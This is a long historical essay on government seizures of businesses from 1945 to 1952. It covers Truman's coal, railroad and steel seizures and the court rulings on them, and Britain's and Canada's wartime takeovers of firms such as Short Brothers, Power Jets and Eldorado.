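Seizures continued at a rapid pace under Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman. Robert Higgs of the Independent Institute counts 28 in labor disputes between April 17, 1945, and August 27, 1946, some covering entire industries, including the railroads and meat packing. The government kept using its wartime power after the fighting ended, when it could no longer argue that soldiers urgently needed supplies.

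The most important of these cases again involved coal. According to National History Day's *1946 Coal Strikes*, a student history project, 400,000 miners stopped work on April 1, 1946, after talks with the owners over health and safety failed. The miners also wanted the owners to pay into a welfare fund for each ton of coal. Truman ordered the mines seized on May 21, and the Interior Department took possession the next day. In the order, Truman said the coal was needed for the war effort and the economy's transition to peace.

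When the government took the mines in 1943, it insisted on the labor board's terms. In 1946 the secretary of the interior, J. A. Krug, negotiated directly with Lewis. The agreement they signed on May 29 gave the miners a substantial raise, a new safety code, and retirement and medical funds. The owners had strongly opposed many of its terms and did not sign it. Under one term, described in National History Day's *Krug-Lewis Agreement*, the owners paid the retirement fund 5 cents for every ton they produced for sale or use.

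The government again kept the owners' managers in charge, though it could remove them. Under its regulations, it would neither receive the profits nor bear the losses, and the companies remained liable for taxes and lawsuits. The owners therefore carried the financial risk of operating under a labor contract they had not negotiated. Control was so much a matter of paperwork that, after an official's order of June 3 ended possession of some mines, people questioned whether the government still held the Carter Coal Company's mines in West Virginia. Truman had to issue another order about them (*Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*, Truman Library).

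### The contempt case

In October 1946 Lewis asked the government to renegotiate. He claimed that the agreement had kept a clause from the miners' 1945 contract that let either side end it after giving notice. Krug replied that the new terms applied for as long as the government held the mines, and suggested that the union negotiate with the owners about what would follow. Lewis refused and called the owners "strangers" to the contract. On November 15 he announced that the contract would end at midnight on November 20. The miners traditionally did not work without a contract, so everyone understood this as a call to strike.

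The government sued on November 18, and a federal judge temporarily ordered the union to stop encouraging a walkout. The miners struck anyway. On December 4 the judge fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million for contempt of court.

The union's main defense was the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which stopped federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on March 6, 1947, that the act did not apply when the government was the employer. The union argued that the owners were still the real employers, since their managers ran the mines and they kept the profits and bore the losses. Chief Justice Fred Vinson answered that the government had taken the employer's place in bargaining. He also quoted Lewis's description of his members as "400,000 men who now serve the Government of the United States".

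Each side changed its account of the seizure to suit its argument. Lewis insisted on dealing with the government as the miners' employer until that status made an injunction possible. The government presented itself as the employer in court but not in its regulations on profits and losses. Vinson declined to say whether those regulations were valid.

EBSCO's *United States v. United Mine Workers* overstates the support for Vinson's reading of the 1932 act by counting seven votes for it. Justices Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson thought the act did cover the dispute, but they voted to punish the defendants because people had to obey a court's order while the court decided whether it had jurisdiction. Frankfurter wrote that the government was "running" the mines only in a colloquial sense, which was closer to what happened at the pits.

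The Court upheld Lewis's fine but found the union's excessive and reduced it to $700,000, with another $2.8 million due unless the union withdrew its notice within five days of the Court's formal order. The government had shown that it could make a strike against a seized industry extremely expensive.

The union still kept most of what it had won in May. A new contract with the owners in 1947 adopted the government's safety code and the welfare funds, according to National History Day. The owners got their mines back with obligations they had resisted before the seizure, and their shareholders bore the cost long after the government left.

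### Who pays for a seized mine's losses

Pewee Coal's lawsuit reached the Supreme Court in 1951. The company had lost $36,128.96 while the government held its mine between May and October 1943, and it sued for the full amount. The Court of Claims awarded $2,241.26, about 6 percent, for the part of the loss it attributed to government operation, mainly the higher wages the mine had to pay under a War Labor Board decision.

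The government argued that it had not taken the mine. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument and upheld the award by five votes to four. Black pointed to the flags, the placards and the solemn announcements that the government was taking possession. Officials had wanted owners, miners and the public to believe this, and he would not assume that it had been a pretense. The miners' contempt case had also treated seized mines as government property "in as complete a sense as if the Government held full title and ownership".

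Courts usually base compensation for a temporary seizure on the value of using the business, much as rent reflects the value of using a house. Pewee, which had not tried to prove that value, argued that whoever runs a business should bear its losses. Black agreed that a government that took over a private business would normally keep the profits and cover the losses, unless it had arranged otherwise with the owner. He considered it irrelevant that the mine might have lost more without the seizure, because the government had chosen to step in.

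Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, and Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote in a separate opinion (*United States v. Pewee Coal Company, Inc*). Pewee had not appealed for a larger award, so the Court did not decide who should bear the other $33,887.70. The case is good authority that a largely formal takeover can count as a taking and that the government must pay for losses its own orders cause. It is weaker authority for making the government cover every loss during a seizure.

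Even the narrower rule increased the risk to taxpayers when an official seized a business but left its managers in place and hung up a flag. If he then raised wages to settle a strike, the Treasury might have to pay for the increase.

### Why Congress chose injunctions

Before that ruling, Congress let the Smith–Connally Act expire and in 1947 passed the Labor Management Relations Act, usually called the Taft–Hartley Act, over Truman's veto. The new law let the president ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days while an independent board reported on the dispute, but it gave him no power to seize a business.

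The change was partly political. The ABA Journal attributes the law to the postwar strikes and the Republican takeover of Congress, and EBSCO links it directly to the miners' case. Republicans wanted to limit union power, whereas the government's last coal seizure had given the miners much of what they demanded.

The contempt case also suggests a practical reason. Under the 1932 act, the government could get its injunction against the miners only because it had seized the mines and become the miners' employer. The Taft–Hartley Act let it seek an injunction without seizing the property, so officials would not have to appoint operating managers, negotiate a contract the owners opposed, or risk having to pay for the losses.

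An injunction could postpone a strike, but after 80 days the workers could walk out if the two sides had not settled. It also worked mainly against unions. A court order against striking would not have made Avery obey the labor board in April 1944, when Montgomery Ward's employees had already agreed to return to work and he was the one refusing to comply.

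## Britain and Canada in the Second World War, 1939–1947

The US government usually gave back the businesses it seized during the Second World War. Britain and Canada took over fewer firms outright, but in several cases they bought the company and kept it. Their reasons also differed from the American ones. Most of these takeovers concerned poor management or a technology the state wanted, and few concerned strikes.

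### British powers over firms

Under the Ministry of Supply Act of 1939, the minister could order a firm to put a public contract ahead of its other work. If the firm failed to do so without a reasonable excuse, he could set a delivery date. He could also order a firm that had refused a contract on fair terms to supply the goods anyway. If the firm missed the date he set, he could authorize someone else to carry on its business. An arbitrator decided the price if the two sides could not agree. *Contracts and Finance* (Ashworth, 1953), an official history, prints these clauses. Like the American law of 1916, they made takeover the penalty for disobeying a compulsory order.

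In May 1940 Parliament went much further and let the government make regulations requiring people to place themselves, their services and their property at its disposal. Ministers could now direct workers to jobs as well as give orders to owners. Under Defence Regulation 55, they could fix prices, control the use of materials and regulate how essential businesses operated.

Ministries also controlled firms through contracts. Under a standard Air Ministry clause, the contractor was entitled to a "fair and reasonable" price, but the minister could set it if negotiations failed. The contractor had to let officials inspect its works and books, and to impose the same terms on any subcontractor with orders worth £1,000 or more.

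These controls left little need for takeovers. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, reports that the aircraft industry grew from about 35,000 production workers in 1935 to 1.7 million in 1943. The public paid for almost all the new plant, and the government was the only customer. Sir Stafford Cripps, who became minister of aircraft production in November 1942, later said that his ministry had to control 15,000 firms. In a debate (Hansard 1944), Lord Teviot, a critic of state ownership, counted only three or four government-owned aircraft companies.

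When a firm did badly, the minister could appoint an authorized controller to run it while its owners kept their shares. Cripps did this at General Aircraft in 1943. With the Treasury's consent, the minister could go further under Defence Regulation 78 and nationalize a company by transferring all its shares to his nominees.

### Railways and coal mines

The British government took control of the railways again in September 1939. In the First World War it had topped up the companies' receipts to their 1913 level. From 1941 it instead paid them a fixed sum each year and kept whatever the railways earned above that, so the owners gave up any extra wartime earnings in return for a certain income. Lord Teviot called the arrangement amicable and successful, and wanted ministers to use it for other industries.

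Control of coal was more awkward. In June 1942 a new Ministry of Fuel and Power took charge of how the mines worked, while the owners kept the property and went on employing the managers. Under this "dual control", a manager took production instructions from the ministry's regional controller but expected to work for the owner after the war. If the controller wanted the easiest coal dug at once and the owner wanted to save it for peacetime, the manager could not satisfy both. McAdoo had avoided this problem on the American railroads by making his managers resign their company posts.

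In 1943 the ministry bought out the owners of the Nottingham and Clifton colliery under Regulation 78. The price of the shares was a tiny part of what the takeover cost. The ministry paid £507 for the ordinary shares and £31,133 for the company's debentures, a form of long-term loan (Hansard, 1952). It had already advanced the colliery £31,700 before the order, and by the end of 1946 the colliery owed it £179,751 for advances.

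### Why Cripps took Short Brothers

Short Brothers, one of Britain's oldest aircraft makers, designed the Sunderland flying boat and the Stirling bomber. The Air Ministry was satisfied with the company's aircraft but not with how it built them. Lord Geddes told the House of Lords that Short Brothers had at one stage needed about 120,000 man-hours to build an airplane, while another firm needed about 40,000 for a comparable one (Hansard, *Short Brothers*). He thought the company's people were artists who could not adapt to mass production.

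Lord Brabazon, a former minister of aircraft production who had given the founders their first order for an airplane, was more sympathetic. He said the firm had managed well when it built two or three aircraft a year and one man could follow all the work. Since then it had hired thousands of untrained workers, while the ministry kept changing what it wanted. He also said the industry had grown sixtyfold since 1939, but Nahum's figures imply roughly fivefold growth after 1939 and nearly fiftyfold growth after 1935.

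The government tried several milder remedies first. Two investigators, Sir George Schuster and Robert Barlow, reported that the company could not produce its share and that its senior management was a major weakness. The ministry proposed a new chairman, but the board rejected him and chose Sir Frederick Heaton, who ran the transport and industrial group Thomas Tilling. Oswald Short, the last of the founding brothers, had resigned as chairman in January 1943, according to *Short Brothers and Harland* in Grace's Guide.

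Heaton's fellow directors overruled his proposals. Cripps then appointed a controller, who reported that he could not succeed without complete control of the firm. By the end of March Cripps had taken all the shares. Heaton stayed as chairman with a new board, and the directors who had resigned received no compensation for losing their posts.

### Control or ownership

Few speakers in the Lords objected to the change of management. The debate was about why Cripps needed the shares. Lord Teviot suggested paying the shareholders their average dividend and returning the company to them after the war, much as the government was doing with the railways.

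Lord Sherwood answered for the government that the railway agreement covered an entire industry, while Short Brothers was only one weak firm. This was a poor reply, because a government can pay rent for one company as easily as for several. Cripps made a better legal point in Hansard (1943), explaining that his power to requisition covered a company's physical assets but not its business. Shareholders also appointed the directors, so a controller who met resistance from the board had no lasting way to replace it. The US Army had faced a similar problem at S. A. Woods in 1942, where the two executives it expelled owned a controlling interest.

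Two other arguments concerned fairness to the owners. Brabazon thought that if Cripps changed what the factory made, the company might sue him for the damage to its goodwill. Geddes thought it wrong to reorganize the firm at the shareholders' expense. Both arguments have some merit, but the government could have answered both by promising to cover the company's losses, without taking ownership.

The government also had a lot of money at stake. Brabazon said it had put in nearly three times the company's capital. An MP said the company's bank loans were more than £1.5 million, and Cripps confirmed that they were very large but denied that finance was the main reason for the takeover.

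### The price of the shares

The Treasury set the price at 29 shillings and 3 pence for each ordinary share and 22 shillings and 3 pence for each preference share, the middle of the market quotations on March 17 (Hansard, 1943). An ordinary share had a face value of 5 shillings, so someone with 100 of them received £146 5s for shares with a total face value of £25.

Shareholders had three months to appeal to an independent accountant appointed by the Lord Chief Justice. The accountant's award would bind the government only if it raised the price. Lord Listowel, who spoke for Labour, considered this too generous.

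The market price of a share did not include the value of controlling the company. Investors who trade small numbers of shares pay nothing for control, whereas someone who buys the whole business normally pays extra for it. Shareholders argued in court that they should receive their part of what the entire company was worth. The House of Lords rejected the claim in 1948, so the government could acquire full control without paying extra for it.

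The owners also had no right to get their shares back. According to Teviot, Harold Macmillan had assured MPs in 1941 that the regulation applied only in wartime. Cripps now told the House of Commons that it contained no provision for returning shares at any time, and that any change would be up to a later government. Prime Minister Winston Churchill denied that the takeover was nationalization by stealth and promised a review of the whole question after the war.

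Evidence about output under the new board is much weaker than the evidence about the old management. One Labour MP claimed that Cripps's action had encouraged workers across the country, but Sherwood gave the Lords no production figures for the period after the takeover. The comparison of man-hours shows that Short Brothers had a serious problem, but not that the takeover solved it. Some improvement was likely anyway as new workers gained experience.

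### Power Jets: a research company without private money

Frank Whittle was a Royal Air Force officer with a design for a jet engine. In January 1936 he and two former RAF pilots, Rolf Dudley-Williams and James Tinling, formed Power Jets with the investment bankers Falk and Partners. The three men received 49 percent of the company for the patent rights. The bankers put in £2,000 and had an option to invest another £18,000. The president of the Air Council was a party to the agreement because Whittle was still in the RAF.

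The chronology *Power Jets a brief resumé*, which tells the story from Whittle's side, shows that private money ran out quickly. An engine first ran on April 12, 1937, a month after the bankers said they could not provide more than £5,000. The Air Ministry decided that gas turbines were urgent but gave the work to its own research establishment and another contractor. It signed its first contract with Power Jets, for £5,000, in March 1938.

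By June 1938 the company had £1,200 left. The Official Secrets Act now covered its work, so it could hardly explain the engine to new investors. The secrecy was militarily sound, but it left the company dependent on a single customer. From the middle of 1939 the government paid all its expenses, plus an allowance for management and a fixed profit based on the company's capital. The profit could not have been large, because that capital was only about £20,000.

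The ministry also decided who would make the engines. In April 1940 it ordered production versions from the car maker Rover and the engineering firm British Thomson-Houston, and limited Power Jets to research. Whittle's engine powered an aircraft for the first time on May 15, 1941. That October the ministry agreed to equip Power Jets to build experimental engines in a new factory at Whetstone, and sent a Power Jets engine to General Electric in the United States.

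Power Jets and Rover worked badly together. Whittle complained about the quality of Rover's parts, and Rover secretly redesigned the engine with the ministry's support. Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet work around the start of 1943. Nahum thinks the strains between Whittle and the ministry nearly ended the project.

### The purchase of Power Jets

In April 1943 Whittle himself proposed nationalizing the whole jet-engine industry. He argued that Power Jets' shareholders were the only private investors who had risked their money, and that the ministry had passed the company's patents and know-how to firms working under government contracts. In October Cripps told Whittle that he would nationalize only Power Jets.

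Cripps did not use Regulation 78. As he explained in Hansard (1944), the company was using a government-owned factory that was needed as the center of a national research establishment, because the government could not spare the labor and materials for a new one. He told the directors that if he took the factory back, their company would have to remain inactive until the fighting ended. He offered to buy them out instead, and they chose to sell.

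The Treasury at first refused to pay more than £100,000. After the ministry refused arbitration, the directors reluctantly accepted about £135,000 in January 1944. Grace's Guide gives the final price as £135,563 10s. Whittle had offered his shares to the state and received none of this money. He was awarded £10,000 that April, and a royal commission later raised the award to £100,000.

Lord Sherwood told the Lords that the sale had been amicable in every way. Some small shareholders disagreed. One MP raised the case of a shareholder who was a prisoner of the Japanese and could not vote on the terms (Hansard, 1944). Cripps replied that this was a matter of company law.

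The price was nearly seven times what private investors had put in, while taxpayers had contributed more than £1 million, including about £350,000 for the factory and equipment. On those figures the shareholders did well. But the government had reduced what they could sell by restricting the company's access to investors, giving the production orders to other firms and keeping ownership of the factory. Because there was no arbitration, no independent party estimated what a private buyer would have paid for the patents and the team. The owners of Short Brothers, which Cripps had taken over by force, had a better right of appeal than these shareholders, who had agreed to sell.

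### From building engines to research

The ministry wanted Power Jets to serve the whole industry. Its new chairman, Harold Roxbee Cox, also led a committee that included every firm working on gas turbines for the ministry. Cripps's instructions let the company design engines, build prototypes and make small batches, but required it to share its knowledge. Sherwood pointed out that private manufacturers could not have used Power Jets' research in this way while the company competed with them.

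Lord Faringdon asked whether those manufacturers would pay license fees for discoveries the public had financed. Sherwood could not say, but he expected the public's return to be better work. This did not satisfy Lord Addison, who had no objection to private firms benefiting but wanted to know on what terms.

After the war the government narrowed the company's task. In April 1946 the minister of supply, John Wilmot, announced that its organization would become the National Gas Turbine Establishment and do only fundamental research and development, while private industry would make the engines. In his statement (Hansard 1946), he compared the new body to the aircraft establishment at Farnborough, which gave manufacturers scientific data and left them to design the airplanes.

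Whittle had already resigned in January. Evening Star's *Jet Propulsion* (1946) quotes him as disagreeing with the policy "imposed on the company". Sixteen senior engineers followed. Chronicle (Levin)'s *Jet Engine Experts Resign* (1946) reports one engineer's explanation that they left because the government had ordered them to stop making jet turbines for flight. He feared that several promising designs would never be built. An MP blamed nontechnical civil servants for bossing the engineers about, while the company's chief mechanical designer accused the aircraft industry of setting out to destroy the firm.

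Whittle's chronology dates the sixteen resignations to January, but April is more likely because the newspaper report and Wilmot's answer both date from mid-April. Either way, most of these engineers had worked for a state-owned company for about two years before they left. They kept building engines during that time, and in October 1945 Whittle flew a Meteor fighter powered by two of these engines. The change in their work therefore explains the resignations better than the purchase does. The purchase mattered because it let the ministry make that change without the founders' consent.

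The ministry had a reasonable case for the ban. It had already tried in 1940 to keep Power Jets out of production, and by 1944 Rolls-Royce and other companies had their own jet programs. They would have been less willing to cooperate with a research center that competed with them. The Centre for Scientific Archives describes two late Whittle designs as the parents of later Rolls-Royce engines, so the knowledge reached the industry. It also concludes that nationalization hastened the breakup of a remarkably talented team. The government had secured the factory and the research results, but it could not make the engineers stay once the war was over and they had other choices.

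### Canada's state companies

C. D. Howe, Canada's minister of munitions and supply, relied heavily on state-owned companies, known in Canada as Crown corporations. Each had its own president and could operate much like a private business, but it answered to the government as its owner. In the United States, by contrast, private firms usually ran the government's factories. Howe's department also appointed controllers for materials such as timber, steel and oil.

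In 1942 Howe took over an aircraft plant at Malton, near Toronto, from National Steel Car, a maker of railway cars that had built Lysander airplanes there and was due to produce the much larger Lancaster bomber. The government gave the work to a new Crown corporation, Victory Aircraft, under J. P. Bickell. National Steel Car kept its railway business. This was a narrower step than Cripps took at Short Brothers, where the shareholders lost the entire company.

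The other takeover was of Eldorado, a uranium producer. It had begun as a gold-mining company in 1926 and turned to radium after its co-founder Gilbert LaBine found radium and uranium deposits in the Northwest Territories. During the war, the atomic bomb project made uranium the more important product. The government bought control of the shares in 1943, and by 1944 Eldorado was a Crown corporation. LaBine stayed on as president under government ownership until 1947.

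### Why some firms went back to private owners

The businesses ended up in very different hands.

| Business | What the government took | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | Control, for a fixed yearly payment | Nationalized under a new law in 1948 |
| Clifton colliery | The company's shares, 1943 | Passed to the National Coal Board at the end of 1946 |
| Short Brothers | All the shares, 1943 | The government remained the main owner until 1989 |
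| Power Jets | The company, by a sale under pressure, 1944 | Most of it became a research establishment in 1946 and stopped making engines for flight |
| Malton aircraft plant | One factory, 1942 | Sold to the British aircraft group Hawker Siddeley in 1945 |
| Eldorado | The company's shares, 1943–1944 | Remained a Crown corporation until 1988 |

The Canadian government had no strong reason to stay in the aircraft business, and Malton had a buyer in Hawker Siddeley, which wanted to make aircraft there and turned the plant into Avro Canada. Eldorado also had commercial value, but uranium remained militarily important after 1945. Power Jets stopped making engines because the ministry already had private suppliers and wanted a research center.

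Whether these companies went back to their owners had little to do with how well they were managed. Cripps bought Short Brothers because it was badly run, while Sherwood said that the purchase of Power Jets implied no criticism of its managers, yet neither company was returned to its shareholders. The US Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical because of its poor output but returned it to private management in 1942.

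The Labour Party won the 1945 election on a program that included nationalizing coal and rail, and it would probably have nationalized them even if they had remained under private control during the war. But Parliament still had to pass new laws and compensate the owners. At Short Brothers, the government already held the shares, so it could keep the company without asking Parliament for anything.

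## Railroads and steel in the Korean War, 1950–1952

The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 gave the president no power to seize a business, but the 1916 law on wartime transportation was still in force. President Truman used it to take over nearly 200 railroads in the summer of 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and the Army held most of them for 21 months. In April 1952 he seized the steel mills without relying on any statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks.

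### The railroad dispute

The railroad dispute was mainly about yardmen, who worked on trains inside the freight yards and normally worked 48 hours a week. In March 1949 the trainmen's and conductors' unions asked for a 40-hour week at the same weekly pay, which most large industries had already granted. This would have required a raise of about 31 cents an hour. In June 1950 an emergency board appointed by Truman under the Railway Labor Act recommended the shorter week with a raise of 18 cents. The companies accepted the recommendation, but the unions refused.

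On August 4 the two unions asked Truman to seize the railroads. They may have liked the idea because the coal miners had won a good contract from the government after it seized the mines in 1946. Truman's assistant John Steelman tried to mediate, but the unions called a national strike for August 28. Truman ordered the seizure on August 25, and the unions called off the strike. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1950), he called seizure "imperative for the protection of our citizens".

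Truman had already seized one large railroad, the Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific, during a switchmen's strike in July. Three rail unions described that strike in a brief they filed in the steel case, *Brief for Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, by O'Brien, Weyand and colleagues. The unions said the switchmen had kept moving troops, war supplies and materials for defense contractors, and had accepted the government's word on which freight was military. If so, the strike threatened civilian trade much more than the army in Korea.

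Truman's August order cited both the 1916 law and the powers of his office (*Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, Truman Library, 1950). The law applied "in time of war", but Congress had not declared war over Korea. The unions challenged the law in court, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its power to the president.

### Railroad presidents in uniform

Karl Bendetsen, the assistant secretary of the Army responsible for the railroads, had never run a railroad. He divided the network into seven regions and put a railroad executive in charge of each. The presidents of the Southern, the New York Central and the Baltimore & Ohio were among them, all recalled to active duty as reserve officers. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Dispute Between the Railway Carriers and Four Operating Brotherhoods* (1951) found no union official in this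 organization. During the First World War, McAdoo had made his railroad managers give up their company posts.

The Army needed few people because it changed little about how the railroads ran. Kirkpatrick (2007), in *When an Army at war must help at home*, counts 46 officers, one sergeant and eight civilian clerks on full-time railroad duty. Within days of the takeover, the Army signed an operating agreement with each company that left the company in charge. The government would use only the rights it needed to prevent an interruption of service. According to the unions, it raised no flags, put no representatives at the companies and made no inventory of the property.

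The companies also kept their profits. The unions calculated from official reports that the railroads earned $1.66 billion after taxes during the seizure. In the First World War the government had paid the owners a fixed rent and taken the profit or loss itself. Bendetsen instead hoped to end the 1950 seizure with an exchange of releases, in which each company would give up any claim to compensation and the government would give up any claim to the company's profits. This would protect taxpayers, but it also meant that a profitable railroad lost very little under government control.

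### Twenty-one months without a settlement

Truman's order kept the existing terms of employment in place while the two sides negotiated. In December 1950 yardmen in Birmingham, Alabama, walked out without their union's approval, and the strike spread to about 10,000 men on 14 major railroads. The Army went to court, and Truman appealed to the strikers by radio. They returned to work within days.

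On December 21 Steelman persuaded the heads of four unions to sign a settlement. It would have raised hourly pay by 25 cents for yardmen and 10 cents for road crews by January, with further adjustments for the cost of living. The unions' committees rejected it, and the White House accused the union leaders of bad faith. The Senate committee later found the accusation unfair, because the leaders had told federal mediators that their committees would have to approve any agreement.

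After the rejection, so many yardmen called in sick that the whole network was crippled. Federal courts fined the trainmen's union $100,000 for contempt. On February 8, 1951, the Army ordered absent workers to return within 48 hours or lose their jobs and seniority. It also told the companies to raise pay by 12½ cents an hour for yardmen and 5 cents for road crews, half of what Steelman's settlement had offered. O'Brien and colleagues said that when a company refused to pay the raise, the Army only suggested more bargaining.

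The trainmen settled in May 1951, but the engineers, firemen and conductors, about 150,000 workers, held out for another year. On March 9, 1952, they struck parts of the New York Central and the St. Louis terminal railroad. According to the unions, a New York Central vice president promptly called to offer a meeting and indicated he would consider much better terms. Two days later a court ordered the strikers back to work, and he canceled the meeting.

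This is the unions' best evidence that seizure had removed the companies' reason to bargain, but it is their own account. The Senate committee thought both sides were partly to blame for how long the dispute had lasted. The conductors' union, one of the three behind the brief, had asked for the seizure.

The three unions settled on May 21, 1952, for raises of 22½ to 37 cents, according to Time, which called the outcome a "bitter object lesson" for unionists who liked the idea of government seizure. The raises look better than Steelman's offer of December 1950, but that offer included cost-of-living adjustments, so the unions may have gained little by waiting. In a letter of May 23, Truman (1952) told the Army to give up the railroads, and it did so that day.

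The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare praised the Army for keeping the trains running. But it said that workers naturally saw the Army's decisions as those of management, "further armed with the power of Government". The committee wanted seizure to be unattractive and unpredictable enough that both sides would try to avoid it. The unions cited the lawyer Eugene Gerhart's more specific proposal to pay a seized company a fair rent and send the rest of its profit to the Treasury. Workers who had lost the right to strike would then be working for the public, and the owners would have a reason to settle.

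### The steel dispute

The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire on December 31, 1951. The United Steelworkers wanted higher pay, better conditions and a union shop, which would require everyone in the mills to belong to the union. But the government controlled wages and prices to hold down wartime inflation, and the companies did not want to agree to a raise until they knew how much more they could charge for steel.

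On December 22 Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which had members from unions, industry and the public. The union postponed its strike while the board worked, then postponed it again. On March 20, 1952, the board recommended a wage increase that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* gives as 26 cents an hour. The industry members dissented. The union accepted the recommendations, but the companies rejected them.

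In newspaper advertisements, the companies said the recommendations would raise their direct employment costs by 30 cents an hour per worker. They denied demanding a price increase of $12 a ton, but said the recommendations would eventually cost them that much. One federal agency had recommended a large raise, and the companies wanted a price increase in return. According to the ABA Journal, the Office of Price Stabilization, the federal price-control agency, considered their request opportunistic and cut it back. On April 4 the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

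Truman could have sought an 80-day injunction under the Taft–Hartley Act. The government argued that the board's hearings had adequately substituted for the act's procedures. By April 9 the union had delayed its strike for 100 days without a court order, so an injunction would have penalized the side that had waited and accepted the board's terms. But the board could only recommend a settlement, and an injunction would have kept the mills open while the two sides negotiated.

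### The seizure of the mills

A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, and the union called off the strike. Sawyer named the company presidents as operating managers, but in other ways the takeover differed from that of the railroads.

| | Railroads, 1950–1952 | Steel mills, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
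| Legal basis | The 1916 law and the president's office | The president's office |
| Role of company executives | Ran their lines under signed agreements; some became Army regional directors | Became operating managers under protest |
| Signs of control | No flags or new accounts | A flag over each plant and new accounts from the day of the seizure |
| Wages | Existing terms, with one raise by the Army | The secretary of commerce could set new terms |
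| Main opponents in court | The unions | The companies |

The difference over wages mattered most. Soon after the takeover, the administration announced that it would change the terms of employment and use the companies' money to raise wages and benefits. The owners expected to get their mills back eventually, but not the money paid out in wages, and a raise would be hard to reverse. They immediately sued Sawyer.

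Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and sent a second message on April 21. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it, and members argued over Truman's refusal to use the Taft–Hartley Act. That summer Congress replaced the Wage Stabilization Board with a new board that lacked the old one's power to recommend how to settle disputes.

In the district court, government lawyers told Judge David Pine that a president had unlimited power in a national crisis and could decide for himself what counted as a crisis. They cited past seizures that nobody had challenged as support. Pine disagreed that "several repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts sanctify those committed thereafter". He ruled against the seizure on April 29, and the steelworkers walked out the same day. They returned a few days later, after a higher court put his order on hold.

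The Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to hear the case. It let the government keep the mills in the meantime but barred Sawyer from changing wages without the agreement of both sides. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the steelworkers said that the companies began to bargain seriously after Pine's ruling because they feared Truman would otherwise impose a higher raise. The union said they stopped once the Court removed that threat. For the rest of the seizure, the steel companies were in much the same position as the railroads, since the government was preventing a strike and could not raise wages without their consent.

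### The ruling of June 2

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed some takings, and called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome". Black also noted that in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment to the Taft–Hartley bill that would have allowed seizures in emergencies. He wrote that being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to prevent a strike, and that doing so was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

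Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but used a more flexible scale of presidential power. He placed the steel seizure at the weakest end, where a president acts against the will of Congress, because Congress had chosen other ways to deal with strikes. Robert Higgs of the Independent Institute notes that only two justices in the majority, Black and William Douglas, explicitly rejected any presidential power to seize an industry without authority from Congress. Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, accepted that such a power existed, as did the three dissenters.

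### The strike and the settlement

The steelworkers struck again on the day of the ruling and stayed out for 53 days. *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952*, a Labor Department report (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953), gives the length as 59 days, probably because it includes the earlier walkout that followed Pine's ruling. About 560,000 workers took part. The dispute accounted for nearly 24 million lost working days, around two-fifths of all those lost to strikes in the United States that year.

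The companies said the strike reduced the country's steel output by about 260,000 tons a day. At that rate, the loss over 53 days would have been almost 14 million tons. During the strike, they also estimated that the average worker had already lost about $500 in wages, or around 250 hours' pay. The companies published these figures to press the union to settle, so they had no reason to understate them.

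The major companies and the union reached a two-year agreement in late July. The Arizona Republic reported an average raise of 16 cents on hourly earnings of just under $2, with six paid holidays and double pay for working on them. New employees had to join the union but could leave during the last 15 days of their first month. Existing nonmembers did not have to join.

The raise was smaller than the board's 26 cents, but the board's figure probably included benefits. A better comparison uses the companies' own estimates, which were 30 cents an hour for the board's proposals and about 25 cents for the package the companies offered in June. That offer already included an average raise of 16 cents and six paid holidays.

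The final agreement contained the same raise and number of holidays, so the last weeks of the strike were probably more about union membership than pay. The companies had blamed the strike on the demand for compulsory membership, and the union settled for a weaker rule than it had wanted. The government also let the companies raise steel prices, which it had resisted in the spring. It might have avoided both the seizure and the strike by settling the price question in March.

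### Was there an emergency?

Truman said in his order of April 8 that a stoppage would "immediately jeopardize and imperil our national defense". Nearly every weapon contained steel, so a long enough stoppage at most of the country's mills was bound to affect arms production. During the strike, the companies also said that it was hurting the defense program and that the stoppage at the iron mines was especially serious. They had fought the seizure in court, but now had a reason to emphasize the danger because they wanted the public to blame the union.

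The claim that the danger was immediate is much weaker. After June 2, Truman could still have sought an 80-day injunction under the Taft–Hartley Act, but did not. An injunction obtained in early June would have lasted until late August, about a month after the strike ended. If he had believed that even a short stoppage would endanger American troops, he would have had a strong reason to seek one. When a justice asked whether the steel companies had any contracts with the government, the government's lawyer did not know of any, but this is weaker evidence because arms makers bought much of their steel directly from the mills.

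Herlihy and colleagues describe another nationwide strike that spring, in the oil industry. It began on April 30 and idled about 58,000 workers, most of whom were back by the end of May. Truman had referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, but the board returned it to the two sides, who settled without a seizure. This shows that Truman did not treat every strike in an essential wartime industry as grounds for seizure. But the oil strike was only about a tenth the size of the steel strike, so it does not show that the country could have ignored a steel stoppage.

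### Why Truman chose seizure

The historian Maeva Marcus, who wrote a book on the steel case, argues that Truman and his staff expected to win in court because the Supreme Court had taken a broad view of presidential power in wartime. Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, and Truman himself had appointed four of them. The railroad seizure also supports Marcus's explanation. By April 1952 the Army had held the railroads for more than 19 months, and a Senate committee had written in 1951 that the president "unquestionably" had the power to seize an industry in a dangerous labor dispute.

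Higgs, who quotes Marcus, also points to habit, suggesting that after so many seizures in 1945 and 1946, Truman no longer worried about whether he could seize an industry again. This is plausible but hard to prove, and Truman's earlier seizures had usually rested at least partly on a statute. Both explanations show why he thought a seizure would succeed, but not why he preferred it to an injunction.

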